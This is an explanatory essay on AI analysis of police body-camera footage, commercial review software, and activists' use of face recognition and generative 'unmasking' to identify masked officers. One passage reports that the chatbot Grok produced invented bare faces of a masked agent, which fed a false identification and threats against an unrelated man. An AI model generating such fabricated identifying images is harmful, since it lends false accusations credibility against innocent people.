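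| Officers with cameras | Calls with at least one camera | Calls where an officer without a camera has a partner with one | Fall in force that the trial would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in four | 44% | 25% | 16% |
| One in three | 56% | 33% | 14% |
| One in two | 75% | 50% | 11% |

The Brazilian team avoided much of this by comparing calls instead of officers and equipping only a third of officers, so that about half of the calls would have a camera. They argue that cruder designs explain many of the earlier null results. That may be true in some cities but is less convincing for Washington. About a third of calls there brought officers from both groups together, which could have made a real reduction look half as large but would not by itself have made it look like an increase. Yokum and colleagues also checked whether use of force and complaints had fallen among all officers once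 the cameras arrived, as would be expected if contamination had hidden an effect, and found no change. They considered whether phones and security cameras had already changed behaviour, leaving body cameras with no further effect, but body cameras made no difference at night either, when fewer other cameras are recording.

The third possible explanation is that hardly anyone watches the footage. Police departments and outsiders such as prosecutors and journalists together review 5% of it or less, according to research cited in *Does automated feedback impact the acceptability of AI-generated police body worn camera review?* (Watts, del Pozo and colleagues, 2025). Phoenix officers uploaded more than 483,000 hours in 2020, which would take about 240 people working full time for a year to watch at normal speed. An officer who knows this has little reason to worry about a camera unless somebody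 dies or complains. In Santa Catarina, supervisors routinely reviewed videos and officers expected them to, which may matter as much as the design of the trial. No experiment has yet settled how much each explanation contributes.

### What the camera's position hides

Even footage that people watch can mislead them, because a camera on an officer's chest shows little of the officer. Broderick Turner and colleagues, in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* (2019), ran eight experiments with 2,119 participants. They showed people the same incident from either a body camera or a dashboard camera, using staged scenes and real police videos. Those who saw the body-camera version judged the officer's actions less intentional.

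This was partly because the officer was less visible. Dashboard footage shows a person stepping forward and swinging an arm, while body-camera footage is shaky and shows perhaps a hand. The difference could matter in court, since intent can separate a crime from an accident. Neither angle is the correct one, but a department that releases only body-camera footage gives the public the view that tends to favour its officer, so a bystander's clip of the same events is useful even when the official recording is complete.

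### Measuring how officers speak

AI could help analyse the footage that nobody watches. Researchers began with what officers say, because software can analyse words more easily than pictures and at much lower cost. *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect* (2017), by Rob Voigt and colleagues, became the model for later studies. It used footage of 981 traffic stops made by 245 officers in Oakland, California, in April 2014, involving 682 Black drivers and 299 white ones. Transcribers typed out the speech, which gave 36,738 usable remarks by officers.

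The researchers then asked people to rate 414 of these remarks, with at least ten raters for each. The raters read each remark together with what the driver had just said, without knowing the driver's race, and scored how respectful, polite, friendly, formal and impartial the officer was. The researchers used statistical analysis to reduce the five scores to two, one for respect and one for formality.

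The researchers then built a model to predict the respect score from the words alone. It counted features that linguists associate with politeness and gave each a weight. Apologies, thanks, formal titles such as "sir" and concern for the driver's safety raised the score. First names, informal titles such as "bro" and instructions to keep hands on the wheel lowered it. The model explained only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings, but its errors were about as large as those of a typical human rater.

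Finally, the researchers scored every remark for respect. White drivers were 57% more likely to hear a remark from the most respectful tenth, and Black drivers were 61% more likely to hear one from the least respectful tenth. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for the officer's race, the seriousness of the offence, the location and the outcome of the stop.

A model this imprecise can still measure a department well, because random errors tend to cancel out over tens of thousands of remarks. The dozen remarks in a single stop are too few for that, so the same model would be a poor basis for disciplining one officer. It also works from a transcript, which omits tone of voice and gesture. Averaging doesn't remove errors that always run in one direction, such as those of a transcriber or speech-recognition program that consistently mistranscribes one group's speech.

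*Escalated police stops of Black men are linguistically and psychologically distinct in their earliest moments* (Eugenia Rho and colleagues, 2023) examined the officer's first 45 words in 577 stops of Black drivers. Stops that ended in a search, handcuffing or an arrest were nearly three times as likely to begin with an order, and the officer was less likely to give a reason for the stop. The orders may have provoked the escalation, but an officer who already expects trouble may also give more orders. Recordings can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show what the officer knew or feared on the way to the car.

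In New York, researchers are using AI to assess whether officers act legally rather than whether they are polite. In 2013 a federal court found that the city's stop-and-frisk practices violated the constitution, and the oversight that followed led to approval of two studies of body-camera footage. According to *The Study*, a website about one of them, a Stanford-affiliated team uses AI to check whether officers follow the legal rules for encounters, whether compliance varies by race and whether officers document encounters accurately. Under those rules, an officer can ask a question with little justification, but a "Level 3" stop, in which the person is not free to leave, requires reasonable suspicion, so an officer can avoid having to justify a Level 3 stop by logging it as a casual conversation.

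The team's models distinguished lower-level encounters from Level 3 stops with about 72% to 91% accuracy, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities*. That is accurate enough to choose which recordings a person should watch. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 encounters logged as conversations were really Level 3 stops, and that a model classifies 80% of each kind correctly. It would flag 80 of the Level 3 stops and 180 of the 900 real conversations. Its precision, the share of flagged encounters that really were Level 3 stops, would be only 31%. A reviewer would still have only 260 recordings to watch instead of 1,000, but would miss the other 20 stops.

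### Commercial review software

Police departments can also buy this kind of analysis. Truleo, a Chicago company, transcribes body camera audio after each shift and labels phrases that suggest insults, threats, force or attempts to calm someone down. The company said 30 agencies, including the New York Police Department, were using the product by September 2024, according to *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (NHPR, 2024), an NPR report.

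Watts and colleagues set out the rules the software uses to give each encounter one of three grades. An encounter is "highly professional" if the officer speaks at least 25 words before taking official action, uses no impolite language, and neither uses nor threatens force. It is "substandard" if the officer uses impolite language and a supervisor confirms that this violated the department's policy or expectations. All other encounters are "standard".

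*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (Adams, McLean and Alpert, 2026) reports randomised trials of AI review of body-camera footage at two large agencies, the police in Aurora, Colorado, and the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina. Substandard conduct fell significantly in Aurora, which was under a court-enforced reform agreement. Richland County had no outside oversight, and highly professional encounters became more frequent there. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* cites an early summary that put the fall in Aurora at 57% among 220 officers over six months.

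These are the most encouraging results so far, but the software that was meant to change officers' behaviour also measured it. Officers could improve their grades by dropping the words on the software's list, which would make them more courteous without changing whom they stopped or searched. An encounter also counts as substandard only after a supervisor agrees, so the number of substandard encounters could fall if supervisors became more lenient.

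A six-month trial in two smaller Arizona departments, Apache Junction and Casa Grande, also measured force and complaints. Researchers randomly assigned 90 officers to work with or without access to Truleo. *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports that officers with access earned more of the top grades, though not significantly more. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. Some analyses that combined the departments also showed a fall, but it did not consistently remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, which guards against false positives from testing many outcomes at once. The Apache Junction trial had only 35 officers, so a few incidents could determine the result.

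### Why departments dropped the software

Aurora let its one-year, $250,000 contract lapse in March 2024, months before the city's results came out. Seattle and Vallejo, California, had already cancelled theirs, and in both cities the police union had campaigned against the software.

Seattle's police department cancelled its contract with Truleo, which analysed its body camera footage, after a police car travelling at 74 miles an hour hit and killed Jaahnavi Kandula, a 23-year-old student, in January 2023. Daniel Auderer, the vice president of the police union, called its president, Mike Solan, after the crash, and Auderer's body camera recorded him laughing and saying that she had "limited value". Less than two weeks later, Solan learned that the department was using Truleo and complained to the police chief. Open Vallejo's *Seattle police ended body camera analysis* (2023) reports that,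 by Solan's account, the department ended the contract that day. Carter's *Decision to halt program analyzing Seattle police bodycam video under scrutiny* reports that the department had recently renewed it for two years at $400,000.

The software might have flagged the call, since it marked recordings containing words such as "dead". But there is no evidence that the union leaders were trying to hide the conversation, and Auderer said he hadn't known his camera was recording. The department said it ended the contract because of reactions to news coverage of privacy concerns. An employee came across the recording anyway during routine work and reported it, and the department fired Auderer in July 2024. In Vallejo, the software had allegedly begun to reveal unprofessional behaviour before the chief cancelled it.

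Solan objected that officers felt "spied on" and that nobody had told them about the analysis. Officers have a legitimate interest here, because a camera that runs all day picks up private conversations, and software that searches all the footage could let a supervisor build a case against an officer who is merely unpopular. Truleo's chief executive, Anthony Tassone, blamed the cancellations on departments that had not explained the benefits to their unions, according to Open Vallejo's *Under union pressure, Vallejo police chief ends body camera analysis* (2023).

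Officers may accept Truleo more readily when it praises them. In Casa Grande, the software emailed officers whenever it graded an encounter as highly professional, while Apache Junction turned these emails off. Officers in Casa Grande rated the software's appropriateness for its job at 3.35 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.88 in Apache Junction. However, only 84 officers answered the survey, and 42% of respondents in Apache Junction also remembered getting such an email, perhaps because their supervisors could send praise through the same system.

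Civil liberties groups have a different concern, which is civilians' privacy. The ACLU of Washington raised concerns about how much the cameras record about civilians, including people not suspected of a crime, according to Axios' *Seattle police stop using AI system to analyze bodycam footage* (2023). Residents have some privacy when nobody has time to watch the footage, and transcribing all of it removes that protection. Truleo says it can automatically redact identifying information about civilians. But the software can also score civilians' behavior. The Arizona researchers planned to use its scores for community members' "gratitude, risk, and noncompliance", according to Arnold Ventures' *A process and outcome evaluation of automated body worn camera review technology*. A department that adopts such a tool in the name of accountability could end up better able to watch the public.

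### Who chooses what the software looks for

A rule for grading officers defines what counts as good policing. Under Truleo's rule, an officer who politely carries out an unlawful search can earn the top grade, but one who uses justified force to stop an assault cannot. The rule also relies on audio, so it would miss a silent blow. These choices suit a supervisor who wants fewer complaints about rudeness, but someone looking for illegal stops would choose differently, as the New York researchers did.

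Police often work with the researchers who develop AI analysis of body-camera footage. This gives the researchers access to footage, but it also gives the police department a say in what they measure. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025), which proposes software to detect respect and escalation in footage from Rochester, New York, lists the city's police department among its authors' affiliations. *Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (2026) describes a study of automated scoring for "procedural justice", meaning fair and respectful treatment, in which a vendor and the Dallas police department took part.

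The Everyday Respect project in Los Angeles tries to give more people a say in how footage is judged. Benjamin Graham and colleagues describe its method in *A Multi-Perspective Machine Learning Approach to Evaluate Police-Driver Interaction in Los Angeles* (2024). The team first asks residents and police officers which aspects of a traffic stop matter to them. People with different backgrounds then rate the footage, and the model learns from their disagreements.

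Ordinary training would discard those disagreements. If six of ten raters find a remark disrespectful, the usual method records it as disrespectful. "Soft labelling" records 60%, so the model learns to predict how divided people would be. A team can also train the model to predict how particular groups would react, and might find that former officers consider a remark firm while people who have been arrested consider it contemptuous. This addresses the problem that Kahan and colleagues found with the car-chase video, where viewers' backgrounds shaped what they saw. Someone must still decide whose reaction should count when the city disciplines an officer or rewrites its police training.

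*Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo, recommends independent tests of Truleo's claimed benefits, democratic authorisation before a police department uses it, and continuing public input into its design. A city council could write those conditions into a contract. It could also require the department to publish the test results, so that outsiders could examine them even if they couldn't see the footage.

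### What outsiders can do with released material

Everything described so far depends on the police or a court granting access. Outsiders can also get footage through a criminal case, because prosecutors have to share evidence with the defence. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the lawyer Jessa Nicholson Goetz asked for footage connected to a sexual assault investigation after a colleague noticed discrepancies in how the lead investigator described using a body camera. The police delivered 40 hours of video. AI helped the defence find material for a motion to dismiss the case over alleged bad faith by the police, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* (2024). A searchable transcript can reduce the time a small law office spends reviewing footage from a week to an afternoon.

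Releasing such evidence to the public may require a further court order. In October 2025, the Border Patrol agent Charles Exum shot Marimar Martinez, a US citizen, in Chicago. Federal prosecutors accused her of using her car to assault agents, then dropped the case the following month. A protective order kept the evidence from the public until February 2026, when Judge Georgia Alexakis allowed lawyers to release a wide range of it, including body-camera footage. Prosecutors had said they would not oppose releasing the footage, but argued that some of Exum's text messages could needlessly harm his reputation. The judge replied that the government had shown much less concern for Martinez's reputation, as Bloomberg Government's *Chicago Border Patrol Shooting Evidence Ordered to Be Released* (2026) reports.

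Martinez's lawyers had the footage because the government had prosecuted her. When officers kill someone, the family cannot demand footage as part of a criminal defence, and federal agencies have withheld footage in Minneapolis.

Public records laws give broader access, though usually to documents rather than footage. A California law that took effect in 2019, and was later expanded, opened police files on shootings, serious uses of force and certain kinds of proven misconduct. Journalists, university researchers and civil rights groups requested these files from agencies across the state. In August 2025, their Police Records Access Project opened a public database of about 1.5 million pages covering nearly 12,000 cases.

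Agencies had sent scans, spreadsheets and interview transcripts in no common format. The project used AI to sort the pages into cases and extract details such as names, dates and types of incident. *DocETL* (2024), by Shreya Shankar and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a system for this kind of work and tests it on police misconduct files, among other documents. The system splits files that are too long for a language model to read at once and adds enough surrounding text for each piece to make sense. It then extracts every account of misconduct, matches names that may refer to the same officer, such as "Sgt. J. Smith" and "John Smith", and summarises what the files contain about each person. A model can also check the output against the instructions and return anything incomplete for another attempt.

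That kind of checking catches omissions and obvious errors, but a model may miss another model's plausible mistake, such as listing a witness as the accused officer. People still need to compare samples with the original pages. If they check 300 randomly chosen entries and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. With one entry for each of 12,000 cases, there could still be up to about 120 wrong entries. The database lets readers open the underlying records, so a journalist can confirm an officer's role before publishing a name.

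In Chicago, the non-profit newsroom Invisible Institute won similar access through the courts. Its founder, Jamie Kalven, sued the city, and in 2014 an Illinois appeals court ruled that police misconduct files were public records. The Institute's Citizens Police Data Project now covers more than 240,000 allegations involving more than 22,000 officers. A resident can look up an officer's complaint history, and researchers can search for patterns across units and years.

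Those searches were limited because the police filed complaints under broad headings such as neglect of duty, which did not show how many concerned missing people. Trina Reynolds-Tyler, the Institute's data director, worked with about 200 volunteers who read complaints and labelled what had happened. Their labels trained a machine-learning tool called Judy, which searched thousands of other files and helped identify 54 complaints from 2011 to 2015 about how police had handled missing-person cases. Reynolds-Tyler and Sarah Conway of City Bureau, another Chicago newsroom, used these complaints in an investigation that won the 2024 Pulitzer Prize for local reporting. The volunteers had chosen what the software should look for, and reporters took the complaints back to the families who had made them.

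## Identifying officers with face recognition

A database of complaints is little use to someone who has an officer's face on video but no name to look up. Officers normally wear a name tag or badge number, but they sometimes cover it. During the 2020 protests in Portland, Oregon, police leaders told uniformed officers that they could tape over their names, according to The New York Times' *Activists Turn Facial Recognition Tools Against the Police* (2020). By June 2025, immigration officers from ICE had spent months working in masks, neck gaiters, sunglasses and baseball caps, and often refused to give their names or confirm which agency employed them, according to 404 Media's *‘FuckLAPD.com’ Lets Anyone Use Facial Recognition to Instantly Identify Cops*.

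Masks also make it hard to know whether someone is an agent. A man in Philadelphia posed as an agent to rob a car repair shop, and a man in Brooklyn posed as an immigration officer before trying to rape a woman. The FBI later warned that criminals were impersonating ICE and urged agents to identify themselves, according to EPIC's *FBI Warns of Criminals Posing as ICE, Urges Agents to ID Themselves* (2025).

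Some activists use face recognition to try to identify unnamed officers, just as agents use it to identify members of the public. Their success depends mostly on whose photographs they search and how much of the officer's face the camera captured.

### The projects of 2020

Christopher Howell, a self-taught coder in Portland, began building a face recognition tool after police tear-gassed him at a protest in June 2020. He used free software from Google and said he was not inventing anything new. Good photographs were harder to find. The city refused his request for a roster of officers, so he took names from city websites and gathered thousands of pictures from news articles and social media.

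By that October the tool could recognise about 20% of the force. Howell had not released it, though he said it had helped a friend confirm an officer's identity. A tool like this that always names its closest match will be wrong for at least four in five officers, because it cannot recognise them.

Projects elsewhere achieved less. In Hong Kong, police arrested the protester Colin Cheung after he posted a video about his tool for identifying officers, and he abandoned the tool. The artist Paolo Cirio published 4,000 faces of French police officers as a first step towards a face recognition app, then took them down when the interior minister threatened legal action. Andrew Maximov, a technologist from Belarus, made a video in which software seemed to remove Belarusian officers' masks by matching the officers to pictures on social media. The video drew more than a million views, but the footage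 was a simulation, and The New York Times could not tell whether the matches were accurate.

Volunteers identifying officers by hand had more success. On OpenOversight, which began in Chicago in 2016, people upload photographs of uniformed officers and match them to names or badge numbers. By October 2020 it held pictures of more than 1,000 officers and had helped the Invisible Institute identify some officers who hit protesters with batons that summer.

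### One force's official photographs

Howell had too few photographs, but this is not a problem where a city has to release them. In June 2025, after police used force at protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, the artist Kyle McDonald launched a site that compares a picture the user provides with more than 9,000 official headshots of the city's police. The city had released the headshots in response to public records requests and lawsuits. The site gives an officer's name, serial number and salary, and links to a profile kept by a local campaign group, which did not endorse the project.

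TRT World's *Face to badge* (2025) reports that the department has about 8,600 sworn officers and that the headshots include retired ones. The gallery may therefore cover nearly the whole force, but the totals alone are not enough to confirm it.

404 Media tested the site with a picture of a bald white officer at a police press conference. It returned nine headshots, all of bald white men, and the first was the right one. That is a good result, but it comes from a single search, and a press conference usually offers a clear view of an uncovered face. According to the site, blurry or low-resolution pictures will not match, which rules out much of the footage people shoot at protests. Someone who did not already know the officer would also have needed other evidence to choose among the nine similar men, such as part of a badge number or duty records.

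The search runs on the user's device, so McDonald never receives the pictures. This protects people who search protest photographs, but it also prevents him from counting how many officers the site has identified or misidentified. He knew only that it had drawn about 50,000 visitors within days of its launch.

### Old LinkedIn profiles

No agency has released an equivalent set of photographs of ICE agents. McDonald first made ICESpy, a similar tool, in 2018, using LinkedIn photos of people who described themselves as ICE employees. He relaunched it in 2025. When 404 Media tried it with LinkedIn photos of ICE employees, every result was wrong.

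WIRED (2026) examined a version of the list behind ICESpy and found just over 700 entries. The most common job title was "assistant chief counsel", a lawyer's post. Only 39 people had "deportation officer" in their title, and another 27 had related enforcement jobs. In January 2026 ICE said it had grown from 10,000 officers and agents to 22,000 in a few months. Even if all 66 people listed with enforcement jobs still work in enforcement, ICESpy has pictures of about 0.3% of the agents a bystander might film. McDonald called the idea that anyone could use it to find a deportation officer in 2026 "absurd".

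The ICESpy site had only 84 page views and two attempted searches in the week to 6 July 2026, and neither search produced a plausible match. Justice Department lawyers had nevertheless cited ICESpy as a danger to agents when they sued states over laws restricting masks. A department spokesperson did not give WIRED an example of a protester who had used the site to identify an agent.

Most agents are missing from ICESpy's gallery, so any name it returns for one of them is wrong, and the list of results doesn't indicate this. The same would happen in Los Angeles if someone uploaded a picture of a federal agent. A user therefore needs to know which force the officer belongs to before searching.

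### Gallery size and false matches

Searching the whole web makes the gallery much more likely to include the right person, since most people have a photograph online. It also makes false matches far more common. Biometric Update's *Biometric tools shift from control to resistance* describes a public service, launched in June 2025, that searches more than 10 billion images from forums, blogs and social media.

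The table multiplies the size of each gallery by a false match rate of one in a million, to show the effect of size alone. None of these services has published its actual rate.

| Gallery | Images | Expected false matches per search | Whom a false match would name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICESpy | 700 | 0.0007 | A past or present ICE employee |
| Los Angeles police headshots | 9,000 | 0.009 | A serving or retired officer |
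| ICE's own app | 200 million | 200 | Someone in government records |
| Web-wide face search | 10 billion | 10,000 | Anyone with a photograph online |

At this rate, a user of the Los Angeles site would get a false match about once in every 110 searches, while a user of the web-wide service would get thousands per search. To make false matches as rare as in Los Angeles, the web-wide service would need a false match rate of about one in a trillion. A threshold that strict would also reject many true matches, especially from shaky footage. ICESpy has the lowest figure in the table, but its gallery rarely contains the right person.

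The real gap is probably narrower than in the table. The web holds many pictures of the same people, so 10,000 false matches would involve fewer than 10,000 individuals. A police force also contains many men of similar ages, who may look more alike than strangers picked at random. But even if that made false matches ten times as common in Los Angeles, there would be fewer than one for every ten searches on average, so the closed gallery would still have a very large advantage.

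The last column of the table matters as much as the numbers. If the Los Angeles site wrongly names an officer, that officer can use duty records to show where they were. A web-wide search can misidentify someone who has never worked in law enforcement and has no such records.

### Reconstructing a masked face

ICE List, which the Irish activist Dominick Skinner runs from the Netherlands, has combined web-wide search with AI face reconstruction, in which a generative model invents the hidden part of a masked or blurred face. According to *Reverse Palantir* (Manríquez, 2026), the team takes stills of masked agents from raid videos, and a partner organisation uses AI to generate a picture of each agent without the mask. Volunteers run the picture through a public face search engine, then check any profiles it finds before the site publishes a name.

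Skinner estimated that the group had identified at least 20 masked officials this way by September 2025 (Ng, *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?*). ICE did not comment on whether the names were right, so the figure relies on Skinner's own account. He also said his experts could "reveal a face using AI" if at least 35% of it was visible.

A generative model guesses what is under a mask rather than revealing it. It learns from many pictures what faces tend to look like. Given a pair of eyes and a forehead, it adds a nose, mouth and jaw that would look natural with them. The result is often believable because the model can draw on visible clues such as skin tone and apparent age. But two men with almost identical eyes can have very different jaws, and nothing in the picture shows which jaw is under the mask.

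This can be put in terms of probability. Let V be the visible part of the face, H the hidden part and G the generated picture. The model produces G from V, its training and some random numbers. Once V is known, none of these carries any further information about this person's hidden features, so

P(H | V, G) = P(H | V)

Anyone who has seen the original frame therefore learns nothing more about the hidden features from the generated face. An exception would be a celebrity whose face the model had learned from thousands of training pictures, but that is unlikely to help with an immigration agent.

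The invented features can also distort the search that follows. Face recognition software turns the whole picture into one template and can't separate the real forehead from the made-up jaw. A stranger might get a high similarity score only because their jaw resembles the invented one. Error rates measured on ordinary photographs don't apply to such a search. Comparing only the visible part of the face would be sounder because the information used, though more limited, would all be real.

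Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, had studied AI enhancement of faces in much easier conditions and found that it was not consistently reliable. In the Associated Press' *Minneapolis shooting prompts spread of misrepresented and fabricated images online* (2026), he said he did not think any technique could accurately reconstruct a person's identity when half of the face was covered.

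Skinner acknowledged to Ng that about 60% of the results led to the wrong person's profile before volunteers checked them. The reliability of the published names therefore depends almost entirely on the checking. Suppose the searches produce 100 candidates and volunteers accept all 40 who are correct. If they also accept one in ten of the wrong candidates, they will publish 46 names, of which six, or 13%, will be wrong. If they accept only one in a hundred of the wrong candidates, about 1.5% of the published names will be wrong.

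To be that strict, volunteers need evidence that did not come from the generated face, such as a job history or a colleague's confirmation. If they only compare the profile picture with the reconstruction, they will repeat the search's mistake, because the search engine returned the profile for that same resemblance.

American police used similar methods before activists did. In 2019 the Georgetown Law Center on Privacy and Technology found that departments had run face searches on digitally altered pictures of suspects and on artists' sketches. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Ng that searching with an artificial image was unreliable whoever did it.

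AI appears to have contributed few of the names on ICE List. Skinner said that in January 2026 a Department of Homeland Security employee gave him the details of about 4,500 immigration staff, adding to some 2,000 names the site already had. He also told Manríquez that hotel workers were sending in guest lists and baristas were photographing the names on agents' coffee cups.

In July 2026 an immigration agent in Maine shot and killed Johan Sebastián Durán Guerrero, a 25-year-old Colombian. ICE List asked for information, and Skinner said two people close to the alleged shooter came forward. He told WIRED that his volunteers' success with face recognition had been "overblown" and that most of the work was manual research.

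### The false identifications after Renee Good's death

An agent's killing of Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026 became a public test of AI reconstruction, because reporters soon established who he was. Bystander videos showed him with a mask over the lower half of his face. Within hours, users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to remove the mask, and it produced pictures of a bare-faced man in the same tactical gear.

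The pictures were inconsistent. In one, the man held a phone in one hand and pointed with the other. Other versions showed him smiling or holding the phone with both hands (Tuquero, 2026, *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*). A post carrying one of the images called the shooting an execution and told readers to phone the Minneapolis police.

The name "Steve Grove" began to circulate with the pictures. Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, looked rather like the man in them, but he had never been to Minnesota and did not work for ICE. He told a local newspaper, quoted in NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), that he had 20 inches of hair. Strangers attacked him on Facebook, and Meta removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal. He received death threats, according to Slate. People also attacked another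 Steve Grove, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune.

It is not clear whether face search software produced Grove's name. Somebody may have run a face search on one of the generated pictures, or the name may have begun as a rumour that the pictures then seemed to confirm. Either way, the case shows how an invented face can make a false accusation more convincing, since people could compare Grove with the picture and see a likeness.

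Real footage of a masked man can still rule people out. Another post claimed that the agent was a man with a Nazi tattoo on his neck. The Associated Press compared a video of that man with footage of the shooting and found that the agent had no tattoo behind his right ear and had a differently shaped earlobe. These differences ruled the man out, although an ear is seldom enough to identify a stranger.

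### How reporters identified the agent

Officials gave reporters the most useful clue. Hours after the shooting, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said a vehicle had dragged the same agent in an earlier incident. The next day, Vice President JD Vance said this had happened six months before, and the department confirmed that it was referring to an arrest in Bloomington, Minnesota, in June 2025.

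The driver in Bloomington had since stood trial for assaulting a federal officer. The indictment did not name the injured officer, but the witness list, jury instructions and hospital photographs identified him as Jonathan Ross. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Star Tribune identifies ICE agent who fatally shot woman in Minneapolis* (2026) reports that a law enforcement source then confirmed Ross was the shooter. The newspaper published his name on 8 January, the day after Good's death.

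Other reporters could check the court records, and the reasoning didn't rely on what Ross looked like under the mask. But the reporters who identified him were also lucky, because few agents have been the victim in a federal trial, and officials had revealed the connection while defending Ross.

After Alex Pretti was shot and killed later that month, US Customs and Border Protection refused to name the two men who had fired, but ProPublica found them listed as the shooters in government records. AI "unmaskings" spread after that shooting too, and one drew more than 680,000 views, according to Slate.

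These methods suit killings that large newsrooms are competing to investigate. If a masked agent shoves a woman to the ground, a reporter with government sources is unlikely to work on her case. Face recognition appeals to activists partly because they hope it can also identify agents who commit lesser abuses, but it can't do so reliably when the agent is masked and there is no complete gallery.

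### Whether outsiders should name officers

The Minnesota Star Tribune said it named Ross because he was a government employee at the centre of a high-profile federal investigation. Minnesota agencies normally release the names of state and local officers involved in shootings, but the law that requires this does not cover federal agents. The newspaper in effect applied the local standard to a federal officer. With a name, people can look for earlier complaints or lawsuits and check whether an agency is investigating the right person. The Department of Homeland Security called the publication reckless and told the newspaper to delete the story.

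ICE says its agents wear masks "for safety, not secrecy", and that lists of names endanger their lives. It has claimed a 413% increase in assaults on its officers, though the journalist Philip Bump questioned the figure in the Washington Post. The danger of harassment is real even if that number is wrong. Skinner does not publish home addresses, but he accepts that a name is enough to find one, because companies in the United States legally sell most people's personal details. Laperruque would rather make it easier for people to remove these details from sale than hide the identity of officers on duty. That would reduce the risk to officers' families without making it harder to complain about the officers.

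The case for publishing an officer's name is strongest when footage shows the officer doing something that needs an explanation. It is much weaker for the roughly 2,500 support staff whose details were in the leak to ICE List. Skinner has described the list as a "public boycott portal", which communities can use to refuse service to immigration personnel. Naming an office worker for that purpose exposes them to harassment without linking anyone to a particular abuse.

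Activists also risk helping to make face search normal for everybody. New York's police union accused the people behind a site that identifies the city's officers of hypocrisy, because activists had condemned the same technology as oppressive. Biometric Update replies that police have used it for years with little oversight, and that the activists' sites, unlike the police, cannot arrest anyone. The power to arrest is an important difference, but Steven Grove was harmed without being arrested.

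Some politicians are inconsistent in the other direction. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn has criticised the US tax agency's use of face recognition. She supports letting the police use it but opposes letting the public use it to identify ICE officers. Techdirt's *Activists Are Using AI To ‘Identify’ ICE Officers* is more consistent in rejecting both masks for federal officers and the use of AI to unmask them. It argues that unreliable identifications will get innocent people hurt and encourage laws that reserve the technology for the government.

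The objection about normalising face search applies much more to some projects than to others. The Los Angeles site searches only photographs of public employees that the city released, so it cannot identify protesters. A web-wide face search engine can, and it can also identify a bystander who filmed an arrest or a woman hiding from a violent former partner. Activists who use such an engine rely on billions of pictures of people who never agreed to be included, and anyone can use the same engine to identify the activists.

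Visible identification numbers would make most of these searches unnecessary. Portland's police replaced name tags with personnel numbers during the 2020 protests, and a spokesman said people could use the numbers to file complaints. A legible number on film identifies an officer far more reliably than a face match does, and it doesn't lead strangers to the officer's home. But only someone with the roster can match a number to a name, and Portland had refused to give Howell the roster.

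## Mapping cameras and reading police search logs

Outsiders can examine the surveillance system, rather than individual officers, in two main ways. They can map the cameras, most of which are in public view, and compare the map with what officials have said. They can also use public records law to request the logs of police searches. Some mapping projects use AI, while log analysis is mostly ordinary data work.

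### Finding the cameras

In 2021, the human rights organisation Amnesty International began Decode Surveillance NYC, a project in which more than 7,000 volunteers marked the cameras they saw in Google Street View images of New York's road junctions. Three volunteers examined each junction, and Amnesty used the median of their counts so that one careless volunteer could not distort the result. For example, counts of two, two and seven would give a median of two.

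The median of the three volunteers' counts leaves out cameras that most of them miss. Suppose a junction has one camera and each volunteer has a 70% chance of spotting it. At least two of the three will spot it 78% of the time, which is better than relying on one person. If a tree half hides the camera and the chance falls to 40%, at least two will spot it only 35% of the time. A map made this way probably undercounts cameras that are hard to see, and it leaves out any installed after Google's car drove past.

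By early 2022 the project had counted more than 25,500 cameras. In the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens, areas with a higher proportion of non-white residents tended to have more cameras. Amnesty used the counts to make exposure maps, which estimate how much of a walk, such as the route to a protest, falls within range of a camera. The maps include privately owned cameras and show where police could obtain footage suitable for face recognition, but not where police had used face recognition.

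Software can do the first search instead. Sheng, Yao and Goel, in *Surveilling Surveillance* (2021), trained an image-recognition model to find cameras and ran it on 1.6 million street-level images from 16 cities. People then checked the model's detections. That removes false detections but not the cameras the model missed, so the researchers also estimated its recall, the share of visible cameras that it finds. In simplified form, the calculation is:

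estimated cameras = confirmed detections ÷ (recall × share of streets covered)

In a hypothetical city, if a detector finds 60% of the cameras in images covering half the streets, 300 confirmed cameras would give an estimate of 1,000. The study's estimates ranged from 0.2 cameras per kilometre of road in Los Angeles to 0.9 in Seoul. This is an inexpensive way to compare cities or neighbourhoods, but it does not show where the missing cameras are, which residents would need to know to check an official list.

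### Belgrade's cameras and the police law

In early 2019 Serbia's interior minister and police director announced that Belgrade would get 1,000 cameras from the Chinese company Huawei, in a system that could recognise faces and number plates. *New surveillance cameras in Belgrade*, by the Serbian digital rights group SHARE Foundation, reports that the ministry refused to say where the cameras would go. SHARE found technical details of the project in a case study on Huawei's website. The page disappeared the day after SHARE publicised it, according to *Starting the Debate on Facial Recognition* by the group's director, Krivokapić (2022).

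SHARE then asked residents to report the cameras they saw. Its Thousands of Cameras website went live in May 2020 with a map of verified locations. Within two months the map showed twice as many smart cameras as the official police list, and by July it had 689, according to EDRi's *SHARE Foundation presents #hiljadekamera* (2020). By March 2021 the count had passed 1,055 cameras at 473 locations, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Europe’s civil society resistance against mass surveillance*.

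The map was strong evidence that the official list was incomplete. But it could not show that police were running face recognition on every camera, because that depends on software a passer-by cannot see.

In late summer 2021 the interior ministry proposed a police law that would have given mass biometric surveillance a legal basis. SHARE found the public consultation shortly before it closed and gathered reactions from members of the European Parliament and human rights organisations. The ministry withdrew the draft within two days, Krivokapić writes. A second draft appeared in December 2022, and the government withdrew it on 26 December, according to SHARE Foundation's *Round two of the battle against mass biometric surveillance*.

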